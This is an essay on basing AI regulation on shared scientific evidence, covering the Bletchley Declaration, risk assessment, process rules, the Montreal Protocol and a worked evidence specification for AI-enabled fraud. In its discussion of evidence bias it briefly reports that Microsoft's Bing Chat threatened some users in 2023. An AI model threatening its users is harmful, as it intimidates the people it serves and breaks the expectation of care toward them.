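# Building a shared scientific understanding of AI risks as a basis for risk-based regulation

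## Where the idea comes from and what its terms mean

General-purpose AI means models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, from writing text and code to operating a computer. The most capable ones at any given time are called frontier AI. The abilities that make them useful can also help a fraudster, a hacker or someone trying to build a biological weapon, and the resulting harm can cross borders. In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union met at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government as host, they agreed to work out together what the risks are and to regulate in light of them.

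### The Bletchley agenda

The signatories' agenda has two parts. The first is to identify "AI safety risks of shared concern", build a "shared scientific and evidence-based understanding" of them, and sustain that understanding as AI improves. The second is to build "respective risk-based policies across our countries", collaborating where appropriate and accepting that approaches may differ with national circumstances and law.

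The word "respective" means that the governments agreed to build a shared body of science but to write their own rules. Elsewhere in the text, they allowed each country to classify risks in its own way. They did not say how much variety is too much. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration*, welcomed the agreement but said governments still had to agree where they need a common international standard and where each country may set its own.

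The two items are bullet points under a single sentence. The signatories did not write that governments must finish the first before starting the second, and some of the wording counts against that reading. They promised to sustain the shared understanding "as capabilities continue to increase", so the scientific task has no end point. The policy item also includes evaluation metrics, safety-testing tools, openness by companies and public research, all of which help to produce evidence, so a government that delayed its policies until the understanding was complete would delay some of the means of reaching it.

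Still, writing policies "in light of such risks" requires some idea of what the risks are. The UK government's report to Parliament a week later, *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), says that attendees agreed future decisions "must be underpinned by appropriate evidence" and recognised the need for fast and flexible action.

People who call shared understanding a precondition for regulation can mean two things. The strong claim is that no government should adopt binding rules until scientists agree about the risks. The weak claim is that rules should rest on the best shared evidence available and change when that evidence changes.

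The British government at the time leaned towards the strong form. A week before the summit, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, declined to "rush to regulate" and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something "we don't yet fully understand", as James Heale reported in *The Spectator*. In February 2024 his government said that every country would eventually need legislation, "once understanding of risk has matured", a line that Privacy Laws & Business quoted in *UK to legislate on the most advanced AI 'when the time is right'*. The phrase does not specify how to tell when understanding has matured. Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute disputed the premise that we do not understand AI. He called it "overly bleak" in the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023) and pointed to years of research on AI's workings and social risks.

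### Hazard, exposure and risk

Food regulators have distinguished hazard from risk for decades. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, the United Nations body that writes international food standards, defines a hazard as something in food, or a condition of food, that could harm health, and risk as a function of how probable and how severe that harm is (*Definitions for the Purposes of the Codex Alimentarius*). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same definitions for AI. A pesticide on apples and a wave of AI-written fraud messages are both hazards, and the risk from each depends on how likely it is to cause harm and how severe that harm would be.

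| Term | Pesticide on apples | AI-written fraud messages |
|---|---|---|
| **Hazard**: something that could cause harm | The pesticide is toxic at some dose | A model writes convincing messages cheaply, in many languages |
| **Exposure**: who or what the hazard can reach, and how often | How much residue people eat, counting other foods too | How many people receive the messages after filtering |
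| **Risk**: the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity | The chance of illness at that intake, and how bad the illness is | The chance that a recipient pays, and the sum lost |
| **Marginal risk**: what the new thing adds to what already exists | Illness beyond what the older pesticide would cause | Losses beyond what criminals cause with human writers and earlier models |
| **Level of protection**: the amount of risk a country decides to accept | How small the chance of illness must be | How much fraud the country tolerates before it puts duties on AI companies, banks or phone networks |

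Hazard and risk are separate quantities, and one can change without the other. In fraud, the expected loss is the number of messages delivered, times the chance that a recipient pays, times the loss per victim. As an invented example, suppose fraudsters deliver a million messages, one recipient in 20,000 pays, and each victim loses $2,000. The expected loss is $100,000, from 50 victims. If a language model then makes the messages twice as persuasive, so that one recipient in 10,000 pays, the loss doubles to $200,000, and the marginal risk is the extra $100,000. If phone companies then learn to block half of the AI-written messages, exposure halves, the loss falls back to $100,000, and the marginal risk is zero, even though the model writes as persuasively as before.

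Multiplying probability by severity works for fraud because the cases are many and small, but it works less well for rare disasters. A one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths has the same expected toll as one certain death, yet few governments would treat the two alike. The Codex wording doesn't specify the "function", so an assessor may give extra weight to the disaster.

One difficulty with marginal risk is choosing the baseline. Bengio and colleagues define it against existing models as well as other technologies, so a model slightly better at fraud than its predecessor adds almost no marginal risk. Over a long series of such models, the total risk can grow a great deal without any single release looking dangerous.

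Most of the numbers needed to calculate the risk of real AI fraud are missing. Bengio and colleagues find that the use of AI for scams and fraud is well documented, but systematic data on how common and how severe the harm is remain limited. Researchers have established the hazard but can say little about the size of the risk.

More data would fill in most of the table, but not its last row. Two countries could accept the same estimate of illness from a pesticide and set different limits without either making a scientific mistake, because one cares more about cheap fruit and the other about eliminating the last small chance of disease.

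### Assessing a risk and deciding what to do about it

Regulators' standard account of this division comes from *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), commonly known as the Red Book. A committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, produced the report at the request of Congress. The request followed bitter disputes over saccharin, asbestos and formaldehyde, in which some critics feared that policy was distorting the science. The US Environmental Protection Agency's history of risk assessment calls the report groundbreaking and traces the agency's practice back to it.

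The committee defined risk assessment as using the facts to describe the health effects of exposure to a hazard. An assessment has up to four steps:

1. Establish whether the chemical causes the health effect at all.
2. Work out how the probability of the effect changes with the dose.
3. Estimate how much of the chemical people take in.
4. Describe the resulting risk, with its uncertainty.

Risk management comes after risk assessment. Officials combine the assessment with engineering data and with social, economic and political concerns to choose among possible responses.

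The committee acknowledged that the two could not be separated cleanly. Assessors often have to estimate what low doses do to people from results in animals given high doses. One assessor may assume that risk falls in proportion to dose, so that every dose carries some risk, while another assumes there is a safe dose below which nothing happens. The data may fit both assumptions, and the choice between them can decide whether a substance looks acceptable. The committee called such choices "risk assessment policy". It wanted agencies to write guidelines for them in advance and to keep them separate from the question of what protection is worth.

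AI assessors face similar choices. When a model fails a test of some dangerous skill, they may conclude that it lacks the skill or that the testers failed to draw it out. When student volunteers fall for an AI-written message in a laboratory, assessors have to decide how far the result applies to pensioners at home. Each default makes the finding more alarming or more reassuring before any minister sees it.

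A finished rule can also hide its mixture of science and policy. The Codex Alimentarius Commission bases the legal limit for a pesticide in food on field data, although the limit looks like a toxicological number. The data show how much residue remains when farmers use the pesticide as authorised, leaving the smallest amount practicable. Scientists then compare people's likely intake with the acceptable daily intake, the amount they consider safe to eat each day. An apple slightly over the limit may therefore be illegal without being dangerous.

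Some reformers wanted to protect the science by moving risk assessors into a separate organisation. The National Research Council's committee looked at four federal agencies, found no clear advantage in any one structure, and advised against the move. It expected that separate assessors would respond less well to what regulators needed to know and when they needed it. The Codex Alimentarius Commission asks for a "functional separation" of risk assessment and risk management, which need not mean separate organisations.

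The committee thought the basic problem was a lack of data. Laboratories had tested only about 7,000 of more than five million known chemicals for their ability to cause cancer, and reorganisation would not change that. The committee also did not expect even much better assessments to end the controversy over regulation, because an assessment is only one part of a decision. If the committee was right, a government that waits for settled science in the hope of an uncontested rule will still face controversy, which is a problem for the strong form of the precondition claim.

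The National Research Council excludes assessment from "management", but some AI documents include it. Bengio and colleagues use the word for the whole process of identifying, evaluating, mitigating and governing risks. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) also treats assessment as one component of management, and warns that people often conflate the two. The narrower meaning is more useful for judging a regulation because it separates disputes that more evidence could settle from those it could not.

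At the international level, AI is assessed by bodies without regulatory powers, if only because there is no world regulator to house them. The International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the Bletchley summit and is chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, synthesises research and makes no policy recommendations. The United Nations has an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which looks at broader effects on society. AI safety institutes, which are state-backed, test advanced models and study their risks. Governments agreed in 2024 to link these institutes in a network, and some institutes have since been renamed (Britain's is now the AI Security Institute).

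### What makes regulation risk-based

Regulation is risk-based when a higher assessed risk leads to stricter rules and more effort to enforce them. An example is a limit on pesticide residues in a food that depends on how much of the food people eat.

A hazard-based rule ignores exposure. The classic example is the Delaney clause, a 1958 American provision that barred any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals, at any dose. The National Research Council mentions it as an example of Congress dictating which factors regulators may consider. Such a rule needs less evidence, because the first step of an assessment is enough to trigger it, but it may forbid things that would have hurt almost no one.

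A rights-based rule is based on what a person may claim from others, and it applies even where harm is unlikely. For example, a surgeon must ask for consent however safe the operation is.

Actual laws mix these types. The EU's AI Act is called risk-based, but its top category, "unacceptable risk", covers uses such as social scoring that go against EU values, for example by violating fundamental rights (Fry, 2025, *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*). Bans of this kind depend little on estimates of how likely harm is.

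Fry finds no agreed definition of "risk-based" among scholars or officials. Some use it to mean that regulators base standards of conduct on assessments of risk. Others use it to mean that a regulator with too few inspectors sends them where a failure would do the most damage. The approach became popular in Britain in the 1990s as a remedy for supposed over-regulation, so it promised lighter treatment for low-risk firms from early on. Australia's financial regulator, which adopted it in 1999, openly accepts that some failures will happen and tries to make them less likely.

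What the versions share, on an account by the legal scholars Julia Black and Robert Baldwin that Fry adopts, is five tasks for the regulator:

- define what is at risk, and for whom
- decide what level of risk is tolerable
- assess the risks
- sort them into categories
- tie the categories to institutions and resources

Shared science can do much of the third task and inform the fourth, but it cannot do the first two. Even the third task is done differently from country to country. Fry reports that EU countries measure and evaluate risk in considerably different ways, although they work under the same food safety rules. Countries that share an evidence base for AI should expect to differ at least as much.

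Fry's more basic objection, which draws on Black's work, is that some AI technologies present deep uncertainty instead of risk, because nobody can calculate how likely or how large the bad outcomes are. Without those estimates, regulators cannot scale a rule to the assessed risk.

One way around this is to grade harms by something easier to judge than likelihood. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), from a programme that Ó hÉigeartaigh leads jointly with two researchers in Beijing, sorts responses by urgency and consequence. It recommends prompt containment for frequent, fast-spreading harms, and monitoring and early adjustment for harms that accumulate slowly. Where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, it recommends that developers test for dangerous capabilities before deployment, against thresholds set in advance, though it concedes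 that the conditions that could trigger catastrophic risks "remain insufficiently understood". This approach bases strictness on severity and irreversibility, and leaves out likelihood for now. It is a usable basis for a rule, but much looser than what a food regulator would call risk-based.

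## Whether regulation should wait for the science

Governments often have to decide on a rule before anyone can say how likely the harm is. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts early may entrench a rule that fails or does harm, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed.

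Evidence about AI risks can reach regulators late for several reasons. Leading systems improve from month to month, but a major law takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. Tests before release don't reliably predict what a model will do in use. Developers also keep private much of what they know about safety problems in training and their models' performance on internal tests. More research would improve the tests, but it would do much less to make that information available.

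### The case for a high bar

In September 2024, AI researchers disagreed publicly about whether the risks of the most advanced AI models justified SB 1047, a California safety bill awaiting the governor's signature. Seventeen of them, including Bommasani and Arora, argued in a short statement, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, that the evidence of the risk should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before lawmakers pursue "highly committal policy". They warned that a significant law passed without a clear understanding of the risk may do more harm than good. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that month and called for rules grounded in empirical evidence.

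The statement also criticized the use of computing-power thresholds to decide which models a rule covers. The EU and the Biden administration had both set such thresholds, based on the computing power used to train a model, and the statement said there was "no solid evidence behind these numbers". It called for researchers to first measure the marginal risk of AI for each kind of harm.

In the meantime, they asked for more openness from developers, possibly a registry of capable models, and an early-warning system that combines laboratory tests with reports of real misuse. They also proposed a "blueprint" that would match possible findings to policy responses in advance. Two people who disagree about whether AI will soon make large cyberattacks easier might still agree on which hacking test would settle the question and what to do if a model passes it.

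The proposal's weakness is that nobody can tell when its standard of evidence has been met. Bommasani and colleagues define neither that standard nor "highly committal". They list four milestones: a taxonomy of risks, research on the marginal risk of each, a taxonomy of policies, and the blueprint. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) call these easy to agree with and "unworkably vague". They argue that the AI Risk Repository, a public database of risks from the research literature, already met the first before the statement appeared. A condition that nobody can verify can postpone a rule indefinitely, as can the British government's wait for understanding to mature.

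Frazier (2024), in *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation*, argues that research should first identify the risks. Experts should then turn the findings into recommendations, regulators should act on them, and the new rules should fund research into whatever remains unresolved. Frazier thinks regulation will come anyway, because people discover a technology's dangers by using it. But companies earn little from finding hidden dangers, so he thinks risk research needs deliberate funding if lawmakers are to do more than react to the latest accident.

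The supporting example is car safety. For decades people learned about the dangers of cars mostly from accidents, and regulators worked from accident reports that often lacked the cause. Insurers then realised that safer cars meant fewer claims and paid for crash tests, which gave regulators better evidence. This history supports Frazier on design standards, but less so on whether research should come before regulation. The tests grew out of accident reports, and regulators now update the reporting requirements along with the standards. Some regulation, such as reporting requirements, has to come early because it supplies data for the research.

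### What a high bar misses

Casper and colleagues accept that policy needs evidence, but they argue that the available evidence is a biased sample of the risks, so a regulator who relies on it will systematically neglect some of them.

Part of the bias comes from what companies choose to publish. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat, an AI search assistant, threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the technical and institutional choices behind it. Another part comes from what is easy to measure. Developers can easily train a model not to insult a demographic group, but the model may still associate that group with worse things in ways that are much harder to detect. Unprecedented disasters also leave no record until they happen. The space shuttle *Challenger* had flown nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it in 1986. Companies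 that face regulation also do or fund much of the research. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were all among the 20 organisations with the most papers accepted at NeurIPS 2023, a leading AI conference.

All of these biases make AI look safer than it is. Others may make it look more dangerous, since safety researchers can publish an alarming finding more easily than a null result. The argument shows that a lack of evidence for a risk is weak reassurance, but not how large any undetected risks are.

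In the historical part of their argument, which is about delay, Casper and colleagues quote a cancer doctor who told the US Congress in 1965 to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". They also quote Fred Singer, who wrote in 1990 that climate science was "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". They then quote a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed SB 1047, arguing that current evidence did not justify the precaution, and ask the reader to guess which quotation is which.

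The two arguments are similar, but one that was bad for tobacco could still be good for AI. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had already concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, so the doctor was asking for evidence that largely existed. The more useful parallel is in who held the evidence. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recount in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that tobacco companies suppressed independent research and that the energy industry had documented climate risks internally, though they say they don't mean to attribute the same motives to AI companies. Even so, AI developers hold test results that regulators lack. If developers can also insist on strong evidence before any rule is made, they can hold off regulation by not disclosing those results.

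Casper and colleagues make a related complaint about the 2024 statement. Five of its seventeen signatories had company ties that it did not disclose, including a vice president of AI research at Meta and co-founders of several AI firms. The statement later gained a general note that some affiliations were unlisted. Undisclosed interests are a reason to read an argument more carefully, though they don't refute it. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of the evidence that public commenters bring to US federal AI policy, distinguishes issue advocates, who cite evidence that narrows the options to the policy they favour, from honest brokers, who cite evidence that widens them.

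### Rules that produce evidence

The two sides would disagree much less if they specified what kind of rule they meant. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation, while a nutrition labeling requirement is process regulation. They concede that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to hurry with process rules, because those rules produce the understanding.

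Without a legal duty to document risks, companies have reason to avoid creating evidence of them. Lawyers advise firms not to write down dangers, because a firm can lose a lawsuit years later over an engineer's email about a design flaw. If documentation is mandatory, firms no longer benefit from staying silent, and outside scrutiny of the documents gives developers a reason to have respectable safety work to report.

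Casper and colleagues proposed 15 goals of this kind and scored seven jurisdictions against them in February 2025. In the table, an asterisk marks a measure that was only proposed at the time.

| Goal | In full | In part |
|---|---|---|
| A government institute that studies AI risks | Canada, EU, South Korea, UK, US | Brazil\*, China\* |
| Registration of frontier models | China, EU, South Korea | US\* |
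| Documents on intended use, behaviour and scale | EU | Brazil\*, China, South Korea |
| Internal risk assessments | Brazil\*, EU, South Korea | China |
| Independent risk assessments | None | China, EU, South Korea |
| Plans to reduce risks to society | EU | Brazil\*, China, South Korea |
| Monitoring reports after release | EU | None |
| Documents on security measures | EU | China |
| Documents on computing power | None | EU, US\* |
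| Documents on shutdown procedures | Brazil\* | EU |
| Access to all these documents for regulators and, with redactions, the public | None | China, EU, South Korea |
| Power for courts to compare a developer's documents with its peers' | None | None |
| Labels on AI-generated content | China | EU, South Korea |
| Protection for whistleblowers | China, EU | None |
| Incident reporting | Brazil\*, EU | None |

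The EU met the most goals, with nine in full and five in part. China met three in full and seven in part, and South Korea met three in full and five in part. The US had one in full and two partial proposals. Canada and the UK each had an institute and nothing else on the list, and all six of Brazil's entries were proposals. These scores count rules on paper, and a government could collect every document on the list without having anyone able to understand them.

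Casper and colleagues answer the objection that the goals would burden developers by saying that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already publicly committed to the most demanding items, such as risk assessments. They answer the objection that paperwork leads to heavier regulation by saying that it would do so only if the information persuaded policymakers. The second reply is convincing as a point about democracy, but it won't reassure a company that expects regulators to misread its disclosures.

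By mid-2025 the two camps had moved close together. Governor Newsom had asked for expert advice when he vetoed SB 1047, and Rishi Bommasani, first author of the 2024 statement, was one of the two lead writers of the resulting California report. In it, Bommasani and colleagues recommend "evidence-generating policy": public disclosure by developers, legal protection for outside testers and whistleblowers, and a system for reporting harm. Most of these are on the list of 15 goals. The science of AI is too immature to require randomised trials, as medicine often does, so they also count simulations, adversarial tests and comparisons with earlier technologies as evidence. They point out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great harm. The tone on thresholds had also softened, with the report calling them "often imperfect but necessary tools".

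Bengio and colleagues found in February 2026 that governments including those of China, the EU and the US had called for and begun to implement measures to produce evidence faster, including safety evaluations, transparency rules and incident reporting. There is still dispute over how much evidence governments should have before they adopt a substantive rule, such as a limit on releasing a model.

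### The Montreal Protocol

The 1987 treaty on gases that destroy the ozone layer was a substantive rule, so it is a good test of the strong claim that governments should adopt no binding rules until scientists agree. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans and refrigerators, drift into the upper atmosphere. There, sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the ground from ultraviolet light. Casper and colleagues recount that in this debate, too, industry interests cast doubt on the science and said it was too early to act. In 1985 British scientists reported a deep springtime loss of ozone over Antarctica, which existing models had not predicted.

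When 24 countries and the European Economic Community signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, scientists still disagreed about whether chlorine, air circulation or the sun caused the Antarctic ozone hole. Research aircraft were flying through the hole that month, but their findings, which pointed to chlorine, came out after the signing. No one had yet shown convincingly that ozone was thinning worldwide. The negotiators had a well-supported explanation of how CFCs could destroy ozone, measurements of CFCs building up in the air, and an international assessment from the previous year that projected future losses.

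They agreed to freeze consumption of the main CFCs at 1986 levels and then halve it by the end of the century. They also agreed to review the controls at least every four years, starting in 1990, in light of current science. The parties could tighten limits on gases already in the treaty without ratifying a new agreement each time. In March 1988 an expert panel found that human-made chlorine was the main cause of the hole and that ozone was also declining over the northern hemisphere. The parties agreed in London in 1990 to phase out CFCs by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 industrialised countries brought their deadline forward to 1996.

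The strong claim, that regulation should wait until the science is settled, would have ruled out the 1987 Montreal Protocol. Governments instead acted on the weaker claim that rules should rest on the best shared evidence and change with it. The treaty first set limits that were too loose to stop chlorine from accumulating in the atmosphere, but its review clause let governments tighten the limits later.

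A supporter of the high bar can reasonably reply that waiting for the panel would have delayed the treaty by only about six months, although nobody in 1987 could have known that. More importantly, the negotiators knew which substances to cut, a few companies made most of them, and substitutes were within reach. AI could cause harm in many ways, and reducing any single quantity would not make all of them less likely. The ozone case shows that governments can act successfully before scientists agree on everything, but it is a weaker guide to what they should do when scientists haven't agreed on the mechanism.

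### What acting early is worth

*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) recommends adaptive governance, a general version of the Montreal method that involves acting on the best available evidence, stating the uncertainties, monitoring the results and revising. A hypothetical example shows how much the last step matters.

Suppose a harm would cost 100, and its yearly probability is either 5% or 0.5%, each equally likely. A rule costs 2 a year and prevents 80% of the harm. A one-year study costing 0.1 would settle which probability is correct.

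If the probability is 5%, the expected harm is 5 a year. The rule prevents 4 of it and costs 2, for a net gain of 2. If the probability is 0.5%, the rule prevents 0.4 and costs 2, for a net loss of 1.6. The average across the two cases is a net gain of 0.2 a year.

| Strategy over five years | Calculation | Expected net gain |
|---|---|---|
| Act now and never review | 5 × 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Wait for the study, then act only if the risk is high | ½ × 4 × 2 − 0.1 | 3.9 |
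| Act now, run the study, and repeal if the risk is low | 0.2 + ½ × 4 × 2 − 0.1 | 4.1 |

Most of the gain comes from the study. Acting while it runs adds only 0.2, even assuming the government is certain to repeal the rule if the risk proves low. Waiting is better once the probability of repeal falls below about 94%. If repeal is impossible, acting now is worth at most 1.0, and waiting is much better. The parties to the Montreal Protocol revised their CFC limits by tightening them, so the Protocol doesn't show that governments will repeal a rule that proves unnecessary. Lawmakers can make repeal more likely with an expiry date or a duty to review, as trade law does for provisional measures.

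A government that waits may also fail to act on what it learns. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the study finds a high risk and the government still does nothing, perhaps because industry asks for another study. The value of waiting then drops from 3.9 to 3.5, and acting first is better if repeal is at least about 81% likely. A slow study also favours acting first. If it takes four years, waiting is worth 0.9, slightly less than a rule that nobody can repeal.

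For some AI risks, a year may be long enough for the evidence to become clear. According to the California report's summary, the first International AI Safety Report, published in early 2025, treated AI-enabled hacking as a risk with unclear but growing evidence. A year later, Bengio and colleagues listed cybersecurity among the risks with robust empirical evidence. They still had to rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory for risks that may arise from future capabilities, and nobody can promise when a study would resolve the uncertainty about those risks.

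The rule's cost can also change the answer. At 3 a year instead of 2, the rule loses money on average while the study runs, so waiting is better (1.9 against 1.1) even if repeal is certain. At 0.3 a year, the rule pays for itself whichever probability is right, so the government can adopt it without a study. The same is true at the original 2 a year if the harm would cost more than 500.

If repeal is possible, the study is worth up to 3.2, or 32 times its price. Suppose researchers cannot do the study unless the law makes developers disclose data that only they hold. A disclosure duty would then be worth adopting at any total cost below 3.2, even if it prevented no harm directly. This calculation supports process rules only if the disclosures answer the study's question and the government acts on the answer.

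Real governments rarely know that the probability is one of two figures, and for some AI risks nobody can defend any figure, but the considerations in the example still apply. How much evidence a rule needs depends on how burdensome it is relative to the harm it is meant to prevent, how easily a government can reverse it, and whether it produces evidence. A duty to register frontier models imposes little burden, is easy to repeal and provides information, so a plausible concern is enough to justify it. A ban on releasing a class of models is far more burdensome, may drive away companies that won't return, and prevents governments from learning how people would have used the models. It needs a much stronger case, unless the harm is so large that even a small probability would justify the burden.

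## What the evidence base must contain

To judge whether there is enough evidence for a rule, a regulator needs to know what a full set of evidence would look like. The Bletchley signatories promised a shared understanding of AI risks but did not list what it should contain. A workable specification would have seven entries for each risk:

1. **Causal chain**: the steps from what a model can do to the harm, with the evidence for each step.
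2. **Baseline**: how much of the same harm happens without AI, and with the models people already have.
3. **Likelihood and severity**: how often the harm happens in a stated population and year, and how bad it is.
4. **People and places**: who suffers the harm, and in which countries researchers have measured it.
5. **Countermeasures**: how much each one reduces the harm, including those that leave the AI model alone.
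6. **Confidence**: how sure the assessors are of each finding, and why.
7. **What would change it**: an observation that would make the assessors revise the finding.

The causal chain comes first because every rule acts on a step in it. The baseline has two parts so that small increases from model to model cannot add up unnoticed.

Severity estimates are most useful in plain units such as deaths, dollars and numbers of people affected. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), who surveyed 272 experts about 24 AI risks, put every kind of harm on one five-point scale. Its top level covered more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, and intangible harms such as a global collapse of democracy. They warn that these may not be equivalent. A common scale is reasonable for comparing 24 risks in one survey, but it builds in value judgements that governments will want to make for themselves.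 Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) describes China as defining AI risks more explicitly in terms of sovereignty, social stability and national security than Western governments do, but governments with different priorities can all use a count of deaths or dollars.

The evidence base should record where each finding comes from, because a finding from one country may not hold in another. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al.) states that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, while the share is probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Models also perform worse in languages that are rare in their training data. An official in Nairobi, for example, should be able to see at a glance that a figure comes from English speakers in Britain.

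Assessors should state their confidence in each finding, since the evidence for one risk can include both a well-tested result and a guess. Bengio and colleagues do this for cyber threats. For each threat, they give the observed trend and the confirmed uses of AI, and judge how much AI contributed. They conclude that AI very likely contributed to the rise in phishing and deepfakes, but its contribution to the rise in data theft appears limited.

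Each finding also needs a date and the name of the model tested, because a result can become outdated within months. The last entry lists the observations that would change the finding, which makes it harder for assessors to explain away awkward results later. Unlike the policy blueprint that Bommasani and colleagues proposed, which matches findings to policies, this entry involves no decision about what to do.

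### The specification applied to fraud

Fraud is a fair test of the specification because it has real victims, a natural unit of harm and a good deal of existing research. The risk has to be narrow enough to measure, so the example here is payment fraud in which a criminal uses AI-made text, audio or video to trick a person or company into sending money.

The causal chain has five steps. A model produces a message that a target would take as genuine, a criminal gets hold of that model, the message reaches the target, the target pays, and nobody recovers the money.

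Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which people talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o for five minutes and mistook its text for human writing 77% of the time. In another, listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time. The evidence is weaker for the last three steps, where the literature documents cases of criminals using such tools but gives no rates. Executives have authorised transfers of millions to fraudsters, and ordinary people have sent smaller sums to impostors posing as loved ones.

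| Entry | What is known about AI-enabled payment fraud | State of the entry |
|---|---|---|
| **Causal chain** | People often mistake AI text and voices for real ones, and criminals have used them to get money | Good for the first two steps, thin for the rest |
| **Baseline** | Police and banks keep fraud records, but someone would have to separate cases with AI from cases without it | To be compiled |
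| **Likelihood** | Reported incidents are rising, but Bengio and colleagues find no comprehensive and reliable statistics | **Empty** |
| **Severity** | Known losses range from small family transfers to millions, with little systematic data on what is typical | **Nearly empty** |
| **People** | Victims include company executives and private individuals, and experts rate finance as a highly vulnerable sector | Partial, without rates for each group |
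| **Places** | National fraud records would be the starting point | To be compiled |
| **Countermeasures** | Tests show how well labels and software help people spot fakes | Partial, with **no figure for money saved** |
| **Confidence** | High that the fraud happens, low on its total size | Filled |
| **What would change it** | A random sample of fraud cases from several countries, checked for AI use | Can be written now |

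The likelihood entry can't be based on the rising number of reported incidents. The trend Bengio and colleagues show comes from an OECD database and covers AI-generated content in general, including deepfake pornography, not just fraud. Victims and institutions are also often too embarrassed to report fraud. If the share of victims who report it rises from 10% to 15%, recorded cases go up by half even if the amount of fraud stays the same.

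The evidence base must estimate how much harm AI adds, not just count the cases that involve it. Suppose investigators find AI in 300 of 1,000 frauds, and 240 of those 300 victims would have paid a human impostor anyway. AI then accounts for 60 extra frauds. That estimate could be too low, because AI may allow the same criminal to approach far more people. However, Bengio and colleagues point out in their discussion of manipulation that getting content in front of people often costs more than making it. If that is also true of fraud, tests of how convincing a model is will overstate the extra losses.

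The evidence on countermeasures has a similar weakness. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, warning labels raised the share of AI-made videos that people recognised from 10.7% to 21.6%, but criminals don't label their videos. Another study found that detection tools did about 50% worse on real-world deepfakes than on the standard test sets. Both studies measured whether fakes were spotted, which is only indirectly related to whether anyone lost money.

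Some gaps would be fairly cheap to fill. Researchers have already asked more than 16,000 people in ten countries about sexual deepfakes, and 2.2% said someone had made intimate images of them without consent. Such a survey reaches people who never went to the police. A survey on fraud would be harder to interpret because many victims never learn that the voice on the phone was synthetic. Governments could deal with this by combining the survey with a random sample of cases that banks investigate in detail.

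A regulator may not need every entry. A rule that makes banks hold suspicious transfers for a day needs evidence that the delay prevents losses, and it makes little difference whether the caller was a machine. A rule that restricts voice-cloning services needs much more: the baseline, the share of fraud that relies on those services, and an estimate of how many criminals would switch to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards. If investigators found AI in only one or two of every hundred sampled frauds, the case for restricting voice cloning would be considerably weaker, but the transfer delay might still be worth having.

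### What research agendas cover

Several groups have published lists of what AI safety researchers should work on, and a government could mistake one of these for the evidence base. The best known is *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025). This agenda came out of an April 2025 meeting in Singapore with more than 100 participants from 11 countries, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, researchers at Tsinghua University, and officials from the British, Japanese and Korean safety institutes.

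The agenda has three areas:

- **Risk assessment**: measuring how likely and how severe a harm is.
- **Development**: specifying what a system should do, building it that way and checking the result.
- **Control**: monitoring systems after deployment and intervening when they misbehave.

Song and colleagues drew on earlier agendas, including one from the UK's AI Security Institute and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), a catalogue of technical obstacles to governing AI. They covered technical research but not policy research, and wrote that technical solutions are necessary but not sufficient for safety.

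The risk assessment area overlaps heavily with the specification. Song and colleagues want researchers to map causal chains, as nuclear engineers do. They call for field tests of AI's effects on jobs, privacy and mental health, and for uplift studies, which compare people's performance with and without AI. They also want a proper science of measurement for AI, because current tests are often hard to repeat and may not measure what they are meant to. Progress on this work would improve the entries on the causal chain, likelihood, severity and confidence.

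The agenda is meant to direct research, so it lists methods to develop rather than the results so far, which an evidence base must contain. A regulator could read the whole agenda and still not know how common any harm is.

A second meeting in May 2026 brought the agenda somewhat closer to what regulators need. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) added a fourth area, societal resilience, because growing numbers of incidents had shown the limits of prevention. They call the study of AI's effects on society "greatly under-emphasized". They ask researchers to measure how common AI-made sexual images of children are and how they affect victims, and to study which measures governments and companies can use against harms spread across society. Policy research is still officially out of scope, and fraud has no heading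 of its own among the seven policy areas into which they sort their priorities.

| | Singapore agenda, 2025 (Song and colleagues) | Singapore agenda, 2026 (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues) | Evidence base |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Question** | Which technical research would make general-purpose AI safer? | The same, and how can society withstand failures? | How large is each risk, and what reduces it? |
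| **Intended users** | Researchers, research funders and policymakers | The same, with advice for companies that use AI agents | Officials who write or review rules |
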